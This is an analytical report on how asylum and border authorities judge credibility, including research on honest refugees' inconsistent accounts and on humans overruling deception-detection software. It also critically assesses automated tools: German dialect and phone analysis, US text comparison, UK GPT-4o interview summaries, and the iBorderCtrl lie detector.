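Asylum cases lack ground truth, but researchers can get around this by testing a rule on people with no reason to lie. If everyone in the group is honest, every person the rule flags is a false positive, and researchers don't need to check what happened in Bosnia or Kosovo. A rule that treats anyone whose account changes as lying would have flagged all 39 refugees, which gives it a specificity of zero.

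If an asylum office were suspicious only of discrepancy rates above 0.65, the highest in the study, it would clear all 39 refugees. But the study included no liars, so it cannot show how many this rule would catch. A liar who makes up answers on the spot might well exceed 0.65, but one who has memorised a short false story might repeat it almost perfectly and look more consistent than most of the refugees.

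Discrepancies may therefore still be some evidence of deceit. Herlihy and Turner say the next big challenge is to compare the discrepancies of honest and deceptive people. This might show, for instance, that an outright contradiction is more suspicious than an added detail.

The method also assumes that people without a motive to lie are telling the truth, but a refugee might still hide something shameful from a researcher. A voluntary conversation with a psychologist is also not much like an asylum interview. Applicants who know their future depends on consistency may rehearse and so change their stories less, or be so frightened that they change them more. The 0.32 average is good evidence that honest accounts vary, but officials should not treat it as the normal rate for honest applicants.

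### Culture and memory

An officer's idea of how an honest person describes the past comes partly from the officer's own culture. *Culture and credibility* (2023), a review of research on memory and asylum, describes a man who appeared to get the date of his brother's murder wrong by a day. Officials found his story implausible and refused him asylum. The murder had happened after sunset, when the next day begins in his culture, and he got asylum once someone explained this.

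Culture may also affect how much detail people give. The review reports that people from societies that emphasise the group tend to give shorter and less specific accounts of the past than people from individualistic societies, such as those of western Europe. They are also more likely to focus on what happened to everyone. An applicant describing a raid might say little about what the attackers looked like and a lot about how the villagers fled. An officer who expects a vivid personal story could think the applicant made it up.

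Even a test of local knowledge can mislead officials, who sometimes show applicants photographs or maps of the place they say they come from. In one study, asylum seekers from sub-Saharan Africa were less likely than a matched Dutch group to perceive depth in pictures. Someone with little experience of maps or aerial photographs might not recognise their own town in one.

These findings give officials reasons to ask more questions, but they don't provide a formula for correcting a credibility score. Most research on culture and memory compares Western countries with East Asia, while the largest groups of asylum seekers in the EU in 2021 came from Syria, Afghanistan and Iraq, so the review often has to extrapolate. Average differences between societies are also a poor guide to any one applicant, who may be a lawyer who lives in a city and uses maps every day. The evidence on detecting lies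 across cultures seems clearer. According to the review, people are even worse at detecting lies told by someone from another culture, perhaps because unfamiliar behaviour strikes them as suspicious.

### People overruling a machine

People are poor at spotting lies, so a computer program might do better, with a person checking its verdicts. In principle, each could make up for the other's weaknesses. A program can detect faint patterns across thousands of statements, while a person might notice that someone can't take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, as they say they will, because it doesn't run there.

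Kleinberg and Verschuere tested this idea in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020), using statements about people's plans for the coming week. Some volunteers described a real plan, such as going to a brother's wedding. Others had to pretend that a stranger's plan was their own. Kleinberg and Verschuere collected 1,640 statements and used 80% of them to train a program that classified statements by the kinds of words they contained. They then gave statements from the remaining 20% to 586 people.

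Some of these people judged the statements unaided, on a scale from certainly truthful to certainly deceptive. Others saw the program's score and could change it as much as they liked. A third group could change the score by at most 10 points out of 100.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies detected | Honest statements cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
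| People free to overrule the program | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to small changes | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could overrule the program eliminated its advantage. They mostly moved its scores towards "truthful", and did this more for lies than for honest statements. They flagged 25% of the lies and 24% of the honest statements, which is no better than chance. Their judgments were also no better than chance in the cases that were difficult for the program, where its score was close to the middle of the scale.

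The group that could make only small changes was more cautious than the program alone but no better at telling lies from truths. The AUROC was 0.74 with their changes and 0.75 without them. They falsely accused 26% of honest speakers, compared with 40% for the program, but they also missed more lies. Fewer false accusations would be especially useful in asylum cases, where false positives matter most, but an agency could have made much the same trade by setting a higher threshold for the program.

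Loconte and colleagues examined when people reject a machine's verdict. They gave 373 people short written statements about events such as an operation or a car accident. Each statement came with a verdict and a confidence score, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had made up the verdicts. The verdicts were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and the researchers told each participant which rate applied.

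People did better when they saw the more accurate verdicts (an AUROC of 0.76) than when they saw the poor ones (0.57). But the accurate verdicts alone had an AUROC of 0.90, so participants would have done much better by copying them.

People particularly resisted accusations of lying. When the system called a statement a lie, they moved its score an average of 19 points out of 100 towards "truthful". When it called a statement true, they moved the score only 5 points the other way. The more confident an accusation was, the further they departed from it. This may be partly because anyone who prefers the middle of a scale will end up furthest from an extreme score. But that would apply equally to confident verdicts of honesty, and people's departures from those did not grow significantly with confidence. Loconte and colleagues think that people overestimate their own skill and hesitate to call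 someone a liar because of the social consequences.

Asylum officials might err in the opposite direction. *Culture and credibility* reports that professionals are less inclined than the public to believe people, and disbelieving applicants is a routine part of an asylum officer's job. An officer who already suspects an applicant may accept a lie detector's result when it indicates lying and ignore it when it indicates honesty. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that points to this risk. Participants who had chosen to see a lie detector's predictions were more likely to accept a prediction that someone was lying than participants who were shown the predictions automatically.

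Legal scholars and researchers often recommend that a person make the final decision when a machine's verdict could seriously harm someone. Apart from accuracy, this has the advantage that an applicant can ask an official for reasons and a court can hold the official responsible. But these experiments cast doubt on whether the official will reliably catch the machine's mistakes. Officials who overrule the machine on instinct may reject correct verdicts along with wrong ones, and they provide no check if they always agree with it.

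An official has a better chance of improving on the program's judgments if they have information it lacks. Kleinberg and Verschuere's participants had only the text that the program had already analysed. An asylum officer can read the whole file, consult country reports and ask the applicant to explain an odd answer. Neither experiment involved officials or asylum claims, so it is unknown whether this would be enough. Before relying on such a system, an agency would need to test its officers and the program together, because the program's accuracy alone does not predict how many honest applicants officers will disbelieve when they use it.

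## Automated checks of origin, identity and text in asylum cases

The program in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment judged whether a statement was true, but asylum authorities have automated narrower tasks. In Germany, one program identifies an applicant's dialect and another analyses data from their phone. The US immigration service uses software to compare the wording of asylum statements, and Britain's Home Office uses a language model to summarise interviews. These four tools produce findings about origin or text, which an official may treat as evidence of a lie. None of them gives applicants a score for honesty, according to official documents from Germany and Britain and published descriptions of the American tool.

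### Dialect recognition in Germany

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) introduced dialect recognition in 2017. Under its internal instruction *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, staff can ask for a speech sample by telephone if an applicant has no valid passport or if they doubt the applicant's documents or stated origin. According to *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the federal government's November 2023 answer to questions from MPs, the software takes about two minutes of speech and calculates probabilities for five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) and for Dari and Farsi, the forms of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran. It labels anything else "other language" or "other dialect".

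In BAMF's own tests, the software correctly recognised about 80% of Arabic dialect samples in 2017 and 87% in 2023. The government did not break these figures down by dialect or describe the speakers. BAMF (2022) gave a rate of about 85% for that year. It also acknowledged that an evaluation whose results it had expected in 2018 was still only planned.

BAMF used the software 29,632 times in 2022, and in 22% of cases the result did not support the applicant's stated origin. In the first half of 2023 the share was 19%. Staff enter these outcomes by hand, and the government warned that the data are not very reliable. A companion program, which checks how common an Arabic name is in the country the applicant claims to come from, did worse. In 2022 its results supported the applicant's claim in 26% of cases, did not support it in 25%, and gave no usable indication in the rest.

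Some of the dialect mismatches must be the software's mistakes. Suppose that the 85% rate also held for real applicants in 2022. Out of 1,000 results, 220 would fail to support the applicant. This would happen if 918 people spoke the dialect of the place they named and 82 spoke another one. The software would wrongly report a mismatch for 15% of the 918, or 138 people, and correctly report one for the other 82. So 138 of the 220 mismatches, or 63%, would be errors. The true share may be quite different, because applicants on the telephone may be harder to classify than the speakers in BAMF's tests.

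### Data from applicants' phones

Applicants without a valid passport must also hand over their phones if BAMF asks. The software copies whatever it can read, including text messages, emails and pictures, but not video or audio. It generates a report on the countries the person called and messaged most, the languages of their texts, their contacts, their browser and location data, and their account names. Asylum officers see only this report.

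On 16 February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that BAMF's practice of regularly analysing applicants' phones at registration was illegal, as Verfassungsblog's *Like Handing My Whole Life Over* (2023) describes. The case was about whether BAMF could have used less intrusive means, not whether the reports were accurate. A lawyer at BAMF must now consider whether other evidence, such as an expired passport, an identity card or a driving licence, would be enough. If an officer later wants to use the report, a lawyer must approve that too.

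The ruling restricted the practice but did not end it. BAMF generated 6,486 reports in 2022 and 9,625 in the first half of 2023. When MPs asked how often the reports were wrong, the German government referred them to earlier answers and said it could not be more specific. In 2025, the federal data protection commissioner was considering a formal warning to BAMF. The civil rights organisation GFF (2025), which had backed the lawsuits, supported the warning. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, concluded that BAMF's digital tools cost a lot and achieve little.

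### Similar asylum statements in the United States

In August 2022, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) announced a program called Asylum Text Analytics. The government's inventory of AI systems also lists a "sentence similarity model" used by the USCIS directorate that handles asylum. According to *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by the immigration services company Alma, the model searches the written accounts in applications for similar language but makes no decisions. Officers may then review the matches for signs of fraud or a security risk.

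Similar wording can be a good lead. If 40 applicants who used the same paid adviser all use the same sentence to describe a prison guard's scar, an officer has reason to investigate the adviser. But Talking Politics Online (2023) objects that neither linguistics nor anthropology offers much support for using such software to judge asylum accounts. Accounts may also be alike because the applicants fled the same event or used the same interpreter.

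USCIS does not appear to have published an error rate for the software, and it is unclear how widely its officers use it in 2026. In a December 2024 letter, members of Congress asked how the agency prevents discriminatory results (Office of Rep. Grijalva, 2024). The charity Refugees International has sued for records of how USCIS uses AI in asylum cases (Law360, *USCIS Pressed To Unveil How It Uses AI In Asylum Cases*).

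### Interview summaries in Britain

British asylum interviews can produce transcripts of 50 pages or more. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to turn them into short summaries. A second tool answers officials' questions about country policy.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the summaries in two offices in 2024. Decision-makers recorded 334 cases with a summary and 95 without. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes (32%) less on average when they had a summary. Specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or left something out. In a survey, six of the 26 respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

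The Home Office also had a sample of decisions checked and found that their quality was similar with and without the tool. This comparison can't show what happens when an official reads a bad summary, because the specialists had already removed the ones they knew to be bad.

The Home Office began using the tool across the asylum system in April 2026. Between then and July, its specialists checked 203 summaries, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. Of the summaries checked, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. These rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but it is unclear what counted as a failure, so the summaries may not have got worse.

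A bad summary can make an honest applicant look dishonest. Suppose a man gives one date for his arrest, then corrects it and explains that he had confused two calendars. If the summary includes both dates but not the explanation, he appears to have contradicted himself. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses AI in their cases or let them correct the summaries, so he is unlikely to be able to correct the error.

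The main safeguard is that an official should read the transcript as well as the summary. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) stated that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. But if the tool saves time partly because officials read transcripts less closely, they will be less likely to notice its mistakes. Alsherif and Deen add that officials do not have to check the summary against the transcript.

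Open Rights Group, the campaign group behind much of this information, wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. It also calls for an independent audit in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). The borders inspector has asked the group for more details while choosing topics for next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that it monitors the tools and will publish new evaluations.

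### Testing against a known answer

These tools are easier to test than a lie detector. A tester can record people whose origin is well documented, run the recordings through the dialect software and count its mistakes. Testing a lie detector also requires knowing what each speaker believed.

| Tool | Source of the right answer for a test | Official error figures |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect recognition | Speakers of documented origin | About 13% of Arabic samples misidentified in 2023 |
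| Phone analysis | Phones of volunteers with valid passports | None in the government's 2023 answer |
| Text comparison | Pairs of texts that the tester knows to be copied or independent | Apparently none |
| Interview summaries | The interview transcript | 9% removed in the pilot; 22% failed a first check in 2026 |

Such tests are informative only if the examples resemble real cases. An average accuracy of 87% could combine 95% for one dialect with 60% for another. A test on people who have always lived in one city would overstate the software's accuracy for people who have moved around. BAMF could fix both problems by recruiting more varied speakers, recording them by telephone and publishing the results for each group.

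Even a perfect score would show only that the software recognises dialects, not how often a mismatch means that an applicant is lying.

### From a mismatch to a lie

Suppose a man says he is Syrian, but the software classes his speech as Iraqi. An official might conclude that he isn't from Syria and therefore lied, but this reasoning can go wrong at several points.

The first is the recording. If the line is bad, or the speaker is nervous and says little, the software may wrongly detect an Iraqi dialect. The man might also speak the formal Arabic he learned at school instead of his everyday dialect because he is talking to an official.

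An applicant who speaks like an Iraqi may still be Syrian, perhaps because his mother came from Baghdad and he learned to talk mainly from her. An Afghan woman whose parents fled to Iran before her birth may speak Farsi like her Iranian classmates, although she has only Afghan nationality. An official who checked her phone could also mistake her for an Iranian, because most of her calls and locations would be Iranian. In these cases the software analyses the speech or the phone correctly, and the applicant is telling the truth about their nationality.

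The applicant may also be wrong without lying. A man whose family fled when he was a baby might name the wrong town as his birthplace because his parents never told him the right one.

Text comparison raises the same problem. A woman who can't write might ask a neighbour for help with her application, and he might copy the description of a police raid from his own because the police arrested them both that night. The software would correctly detect the copying, but her account would still be true.

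These innocent explanations further reduce the share of mismatches that come from lying. In the earlier example, 82 of the 220 people with a mismatch really spoke another dialect. If half of those 82 had grown up abroad or in a mixed family and the other half were lying, the liars would make up 41 of the 220, or 19%.

A match is also weak evidence, because the Levantine group includes the dialects of Syria, Lebanon and Jordan. A Jordanian who falsely claimed to be Syrian might well pass.

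### One indication among several

The authorities' main defence is that no official decides a case on the software's result alone. The German government calls the dialect result one indication among many and says it helps officers ask specific questions about origin in the interview. If the result contradicts the applicant's account, the officer is supposed to clear up the contradiction with them. If serious doubts about nationality remain after the interview, BAMF can in exceptional cases order a separate report from a language expert. BAMF's instruction *Dienstanweisung für das AVS* describes the software as an optional aid for checking whether an applicant's statements are plausible.

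This is a reasonable way to use an imperfect tool. In the example of 1,000 results, a mismatch raises the probability from 8% to 37% that the applicant speaks a different dialect. That is a good reason to ask where they grew up, but not to disbelieve them. A truthful applicant who can explain the mismatch may lose only a few minutes.

But officers need to know how often the software is wrong to give its results the right weight. When MPs asked how often this happened, the government replied that there was no "error rate" in that sense, because the results are only indications. Indications can still be wrong, and the interview may not settle the matter, because an applicant may not know why he sounds Iraqi.

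Several indications can also share one innocent cause. A Syrian who grew up in Iraq may for that reason alone have an Iraqi accent, mostly Iraqi phone contacts and only a vague knowledge of Syria. An officer who counts these as three separate reasons for doubt will be far too confident that the applicant is lying.

### Germany's plans for AI

The German government wants to give AI a larger role. In June 2026 the interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) published a draft law on AI in the migration system, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026). The cabinet backed the plans on 29 July, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026) reports.

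Under the ministry's draft, software could alert officials to contradictory, incomplete or unusual statements. If officials had well-founded doubts about an important statement, they could also use software to compare it with public information online, including social media. They would have to assess any matches themselves, and people would still make every decision.

This comes closer to judging honesty than the existing tools, though the draft does not propose an honesty score. A program might find contradictions very accurately and still cast suspicion on truthful people, because honest refugees' accounts change too. The draft would also let the authorities analyse past cases for general patterns. It forbids them to use the results to rate an individual's reliability, but the ministry wants the findings to influence how closely officials examine future applications.

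The draft would also allow the authorities to train AI on applicants' data. For residence permits, the ministry explains that a system should learn when to grant an application and how to check the evidence, and the ministry applies the same reasoning to asylum. It notes that the EU's AI Act calls for training data to be free of errors, but nobody can show that past asylum decisions meet that standard.

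The ministry plans to evaluate the law at least every five years. Its listed criteria include efficiency, data protection and discrimination, but not how often the flagged statements turn out to be false. In August, *Lieber schlecht als recht* (Priebe and Känner, 2026) argued that the bill fails to provide the legal certainty and data protection it promises. Dozens of organisations have since warned against the bill (Reuter, 2026, *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren*). In late November, *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (Köver and Biselli, 2026) still described the changes as plans and reported experts' fears that the law would give the authorities a free hand.

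## iBorderCtrl: a small laboratory study and a pilot without error rates

The German and British tools produce findings about speech, phones or text. iBorderCtrl, a research project that the EU funded with €4.5 million between 2016 and 2019, tried to detect lying itself, from people's faces. Its lie detector was for citizens of non-EU countries who wanted to cross the EU's land borders, not for asylum claims, and the questions were about names, luggage and travel plans. Its developers first tested it in a laboratory, where they knew who was lying.

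### From the webcam to the border guard

Before the pilot began, *AI Lie Detector* (Meyer, 2018) reported that travellers would start at home by uploading their passport, visa and proof of funds. An avatar in a navy uniform then asked them about such things as the purpose of their trip, while their webcam recorded their face. At the border, a guard scanned a QR code from the interview and checked the traveller's fingerprints and photograph. The guard's tablet also showed a truthfulness score out of 100, according to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*.

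The score came from a program called ADDS (Automatic Deception Detection System). Its core was Silent Talker, a lie detector that researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University had patented. O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe how it worked:

1. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, find the face and eyes in each frame of the video.
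2. Other components record the state of each feature, such as whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed.
3. The program summarises one second of video, or 30 frames, as 38 numbers called channels. Most of them describe movements of the eyes and face.
4. Another neural network turns the 38 numbers into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).
5. The program averages the scores of all the one-second segments in an answer. An average of −0.05 or lower counts as truthful and +0.05 or higher as deceptive. Anything in between is "unknown".

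A score that pointed only slightly towards truthful or deceptive was therefore enough for a verdict on an answer. In the planned final version, the avatar would also change its manner from question to question based on the scores. If the program misjudged an honest traveller early on, the avatar might become sterner and make the traveller more nervous.

A traveller counted as medium or high risk depending on how many answers the program classified as false. iBorderCtrl combined this result with other checks, such as whether the passport was genuine. Khan, Crockett and colleagues (2021) report in *Deception in the eyes of deceiver* that tools still early in development had little influence on the overall risk score.

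The developers agreed with psychologists that no single movement, such as looking away, reliably reveals a lie. They hoped that a neural network could find combinations that do, without any theory of why liars make them. This avoids relying on experts who might choose the wrong signs, but the network can learn a useful combination only if different people's faces change in similar ways when they lie. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, criticise the project for assuming that this holds across ethnic groups, ages and disabilities.

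They also question whether lying indicates wrongdoing. An embarrassed traveller might lie about visiting a lover, and a smuggler might answer every question about his identity truthfully.

### The suitcase experiment

O'Shea and colleagues tested ADDS on 32 volunteers. Fifteen of them kept their own identity, packed a suitcase with harmless things such as a T-shirt and toothpaste, and could answer every question truthfully. The other 17 received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative in the EU. They packed the same things, but an accomplice of the researchers then put something forbidden in a perfume box in the suitcase: a packet of seeds, soap powder that stood for drugs, or a test tube that stood for an infectious disease. To raise the emotional stakes, some of those with the test tube also watched a video about using the disease as a weapon.

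Each person then saw a still picture of the avatar and heard 13 questions in a synthetic voice. These included questions about their name and date of birth, and whether the contents of the suitcase would confirm their answers. A researcher used another screen to start each new question when the person had finished speaking.

The researchers knew who was lying in this design because they had decided who would lie. But the liars had to remember a stranger's biography, while the honest volunteers talked about themselves. The program may therefore have detected the effort of recalling unfamiliar facts, which an honest traveller also makes when trying to remember a hotel's address. The liars were also following the researchers' instructions, and nobody would turn them back at a border if they failed.

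### Recognising a person instead of a lie

O'Shea and colleagues first pooled the one-second segments from all 32 people and randomly held some back from training to test the networks. The best network correctly classified 96.55% of the truthful test segments and 96.78% of the deceptive ones.

These results are almost worthless as evidence of lie detection, because segments from the same person appeared in both the training data and the test data. Suppose a man in the lying group always keeps his left eye half closed. The network can learn to label his face "deceptive" and then classify his other segments correctly without learning anything about lying. This mistake is called data leakage.

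The leakage was probably worse than if non-overlapping one-second segments had been split at random. The interviews produced 86,586 segments, or about 2,700 per person. If the segments did not overlap, there would be about 45 minutes of video per person. In the developers' later study, very similar interviews lasted three to six minutes. If the first interviews were about as long, neighbouring segments must have shared most of their frames, and many test segments would have been near-copies of training segments. O'Shea and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but that would not have removed near-copies.

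The network had been trained and tested on the same people, so the researchers also tested it on people who were not in its training data. They trained it on 30 people, tested it on the remaining two (one honest and one lying) and repeated this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Average accuracy fell to 75.55% for honest people and 73.66% for liars. The drop of more than 20 percentage points suggests that much of the earlier accuracy came from recognising individuals.

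Even the lower figures may make the system look slightly better than it is, because the developers adjusted the thresholds for "truthful" and "deceptive" by hand, using data from the same suitcase experiment.

### Nine pairs of strangers

The averages conceal very uneven results. This table gives the accuracy that O'Shea and colleagues report for each person in the nine tests.

| Test | Honest person | Lying person |
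|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 57% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% |
| 6 | 72% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 38% | 100% |
| 9 | 80% | 60% |

A border guard needs a verdict on a whole person. If we count a person as correctly judged when the network's accuracy for them was above 50%, it judged 13 of the 18 people correctly, or 72%. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) is wide, from about 49% to 88%. It includes 50%, so this test can't rule out that the network did no better than chance.

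The interval also assumes that the 18 results came from 18 different people. If the researchers drew a new pair from the whole group each time, the chance that nobody appeared twice is below 1%. Any repeats would make the result even less certain.

The network got several people completely right, which seems unlikely if it was guessing, but it was also wrong about 90% of one liar's interview. Both extremes suggest that it tended to classify most of a person's interview the same way. It may have responded to a stable feature unrelated to lying, such as the shape of the person's eyes.

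Gender could have been one such feature, because Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that it was among the 38 inputs. Seven of the ten women in the experiment played liars, compared with ten of the 22 men. A program that classified every woman as a liar and every man as honest would have been right about 19 of the 32 people, or 59%, without using their expressions at all. No direct evidence shows that the network did this, but O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the uneven mix of genders and ethnic groups might have affected its performance.

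Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik add that the 86,586 segments are not independent examples. Segments from one face resemble each other, so the network in effect had to learn a pattern across 38 channels from 30 people. They conclude that it probably fitted the quirks of those 30 people.

### More volunteers

The developers, O'Shea and colleagues, replied that they expected data from a larger and more varied group to produce a more general model that would work better on strangers. Khan and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later tested this on 100 volunteers, half of them honest and half lying. The two groups were more evenly balanced by gender and ethnicity.

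This time the researchers trained their programs on 80 people and tested them on the other 20, in ten runs. They warned that splitting the segments at random would have inflated the accuracy. Their best program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It classified 78% of one-second segments correctly, with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 84%. A neural network, the type of program used in iBorderCtrl, classified 72% correctly.

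The random forest's accuracy in individual runs ranged from 72% to 85%. The results were steadier than in the first study, partly because each run averaged 20 people instead of two. These results are much better evidence that a program can tell the two groups apart.

Khan and colleagues found that eye movements were more useful to the program than other facial movements. This seems to conflict with psychologists' findings that visible behaviour is a weak guide to lying. Khan and colleagues reply that those studies mostly measured single signs or people's judgments, while their program combined many small movements. Their reply is reasonable, but they assume that the program was responding to deception.

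The honest volunteers described a real trip they planned to take, while the liars played someone from a short written profile. If the program detected the strain of playing a part rather than lying itself, testing more volunteers would only measure that strain more precisely. The researchers could have separated the two by asking some honest people to recall true facts they had just learned.

Another problem is that Khan and colleagues labelled each segment according to the person's role, so a true statement could count as deceptive. Someone playing a liar may still answer some questions truthfully, such as whether they have seen posters of prohibited items.

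The program classified 78% of segments correctly, which is not the same as classifying 78% of travellers correctly. Averaging over an interview would remove many mistakes if they were scattered at random, but it would not help a traveller whom the program misclassified throughout, as happened to one of the liars in the first study.

### What an alarm would mean at a border

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik worked out what would happen if 5% of travellers lied, on the generous assumption that the first study's average results hold for real travellers. Among 1,000 travellers, 50 would be lying and 950 would be honest. The detector would flag about 37 of the liars (73.66% of 50) and 232 of the honest people (24.45% of 950). Only 37 of the 269 people flagged would be lying, a positive predictive value of 13.7%.

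If one traveller in 1,000 lied, only 0.3% of alarms would be correct. An alarm would be more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about a quarter of travellers lied.

Better accuracy would help less than it may seem. Keeley Crockett, one of the developers, was "quite confident" of reaching 85%, according to a Gizmodo article quoted by Best Practice AI. The table compares 85% accuracy with the results of the two studies, again assuming that 5% of travellers lie. The second study's rates are for one-second segments, and the table assumes that they also apply to people.

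| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, strangers | 73.66% | 75.55% | 13.7% |
| Second study, random forest | 72% | 84% | 19% |
| The developers' hope | 85% | 85% | 23% |

The first study's results are consistent with an accuracy anywhere from 49% to 88%. If the detector were equally accurate for liars and honest people, between 5% and 28% of its flags would be correct, and at the low end a flag would carry no information.

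A screening tool with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. A guard who checked 269 travellers at random would expect to find 13 of the 50 liars, while one who checked the 269 flagged by the detector would find 37. This could be worthwhile if the extra check took a minute and everyone understood that most flagged people were honest, because an official who treated an alarm as evidence against a traveller would usually be wrong. But iBorderCtrl aimed to make border crossings faster, and it would have sent more than a quarter of travellers for extra checks.

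Neither study gives an error rate for asylum interviews, which differ greatly from questions about a suitcase.

### The pilot at the border

A pilot could have shown whether the laboratory results held at real borders. Biometric Update's *EU to pilot AI facial analysis to catch dishonest travelers* (2018) reported plans to test the system for six months at four border crossings. Warin's *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (2019) described a voluntary nine-month pilot for travellers at the Hungarian-Serbian, Latvian-Russian and Greek-North Macedonian borders.

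A reporter for The Intercept took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the program judged four answers false and scored her 48 out of 100. A Hungarian police officer told her that the result suggested further checks, though nobody carried them out. Travellers did not normally see their results, and The Intercept got hers only through a request under data protection law.

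This false positive is about what the laboratory study would predict, although one case does not give an error rate. If the program misjudges 24.45% of honest answers, an honest person answering 16 questions will get about four false flags on average. If the errors were independent, only about 1% of honest travellers would get none. In practice the errors probably cluster, so that some honest people pass easily and others fail repeatedly.

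Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission how often the system wrongly accused people and whether it did so more often for some groups. The Commission's answer of March 2020, in its *Parliamentary question* (2020), gives no figures but promises public research reports later that year. According to Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the commissioner admitted after a further question that the project had not evaluated its error rate, differences between groups, or the share of people it classified as possible liars.

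The Commission also disputed that there had been a pilot on travellers. It said that, according to the project, the trials involved "only staff members of the project", and added that the project had not planned to pilot a working system. This is hard to reconcile with The Intercept's account, since its reporter, who did not work for the project, took the test and obtained a record of it. Warin also describes trials that were open to travellers.

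On either account, the project could have measured at least some errors. If only staff took part, the organisers could have told half of them to lie and counted the program's mistakes. If travellers took part, the organisers could have checked answers about names, birthplaces and citizenship against passports. They could then have easily recognised when the program flagged someone's correct name as a lie, though not who was lying about their plans.

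### The lawsuit over the documents

In March 2019 Patrick Breyer sued the EU's research agency for documents on the project's ethics, legality and results. The EU's General Court gave him a partial victory on 15 December 2021. According to Breyer's summary of the judgment, the public could see passages on the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, but commercial interests justified withholding information about iBorderCtrl's own technology, including its false positives and the risk of discrimination.

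The agency then released many documents with large parts blacked out. Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest in publicly funded research outweighed the companies' interests. The Court of Justice rejected his claim to full access on 7 September 2023. But according to Breyer, the court limited secrecy to the tools and technologies that a project develops, so an agency can't treat everything about a project as a trade secret.

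The courts ruled on who could read the documents, not on whether the lie detector worked, but the result makes the system harder to judge. The Commission had said in 2019 that independent experts had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions, including the statistical significance of the lie detector, but it did not release their assessment. According to Breyer, the agency said in court that a project's methods don't need scientific recognition to receive EU funding. That policy may be sensible for exploratory research, which sometimes has to test unlikely ideas, but it means that the grant is no evidence that the method works.

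Breyer found a way to restore the text of one of the blacked-out documents, which *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) describes as a plan for publicising the results. The partners wrote that using the system might require legal reforms and that they should therefore address parliamentarians, ministries and border authorities. They also worried that public controversy could be an obstacle. Research projects often promote their results, but this plan shows that the partners were thinking about real use even though, by Breyer's account, the project never evaluated how many honest people the system would accuse.

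### AVATAR and TRESSPASS

An American team had already tried something similar with AVATAR, an interviewing kiosk from the University of Arizona that tracks people's eyes. O'Shea and colleagues cite a series of experiments with avatar interviewers. In the last one, people tried to smuggle a mock bomb past the avatar. They note that such systems tend to measure arousal, through the voice or the skin's electrical activity, as a proxy for deception. An honest traveller afraid of missing a flight may also be aroused.

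Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe an AVATAR experiment in which researchers assigned people to be guilty or innocent, offered them substantial bonuses and had participants carry out a staged crime. The researchers knew the truth, as in the suitcase experiment, but the participants had more reason to deceive the interviewer. The stakes were still far lower than prison or deportation.

The AVATAR team also ran field experiments with border guards from several EU countries in 2012. It tested the kiosk on the southern US border as well. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik write that little is known about the outcomes of such pilots.

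The EU funded another project, TRESSPASS, with about €8 million from 2018 to 2021. One of its tools recorded a person's posture, head movements and small facial expressions during an interview with a border guard. The Dutch research institute TNO developed the tool with the company VicarVision. *Verantwoording AI onderzoek grensbewaking*, by the Dutch investigative journalists of Investico, calls the tool a lie detector and reports that both developers reject the term.

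TNO's *Technologische ondersteuning van interviews in TRESSPASS* (2026) explains that the tool only recorded behaviour and left the interpretation to the guard. But TNO used a card-game experiment to help choose which behaviours to record, based on how strongly they indicated lying. A guard who sees these behaviours on a screen is likely to read them as signs of lying, even if the tool is not called a lie detector.

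TNO argues that critics of behavioural lie detection often overlook how such a tool could help a trained interviewer, who would rely mainly on what the person says and compare any unusual behaviour with that person's normal behaviour. This is more plausible than a universal lie detector, but TRESSPASS did not test it. TNO acknowledges that the project did not study interview strategies or work out how to establish each person's normal behaviour at the scale of a border. The project tried the tool in two pilots with consenting volunteers and examined only what border guards thought of it. The guards responded positively, which shows that they might use the tool but not that it would improve their judgments.

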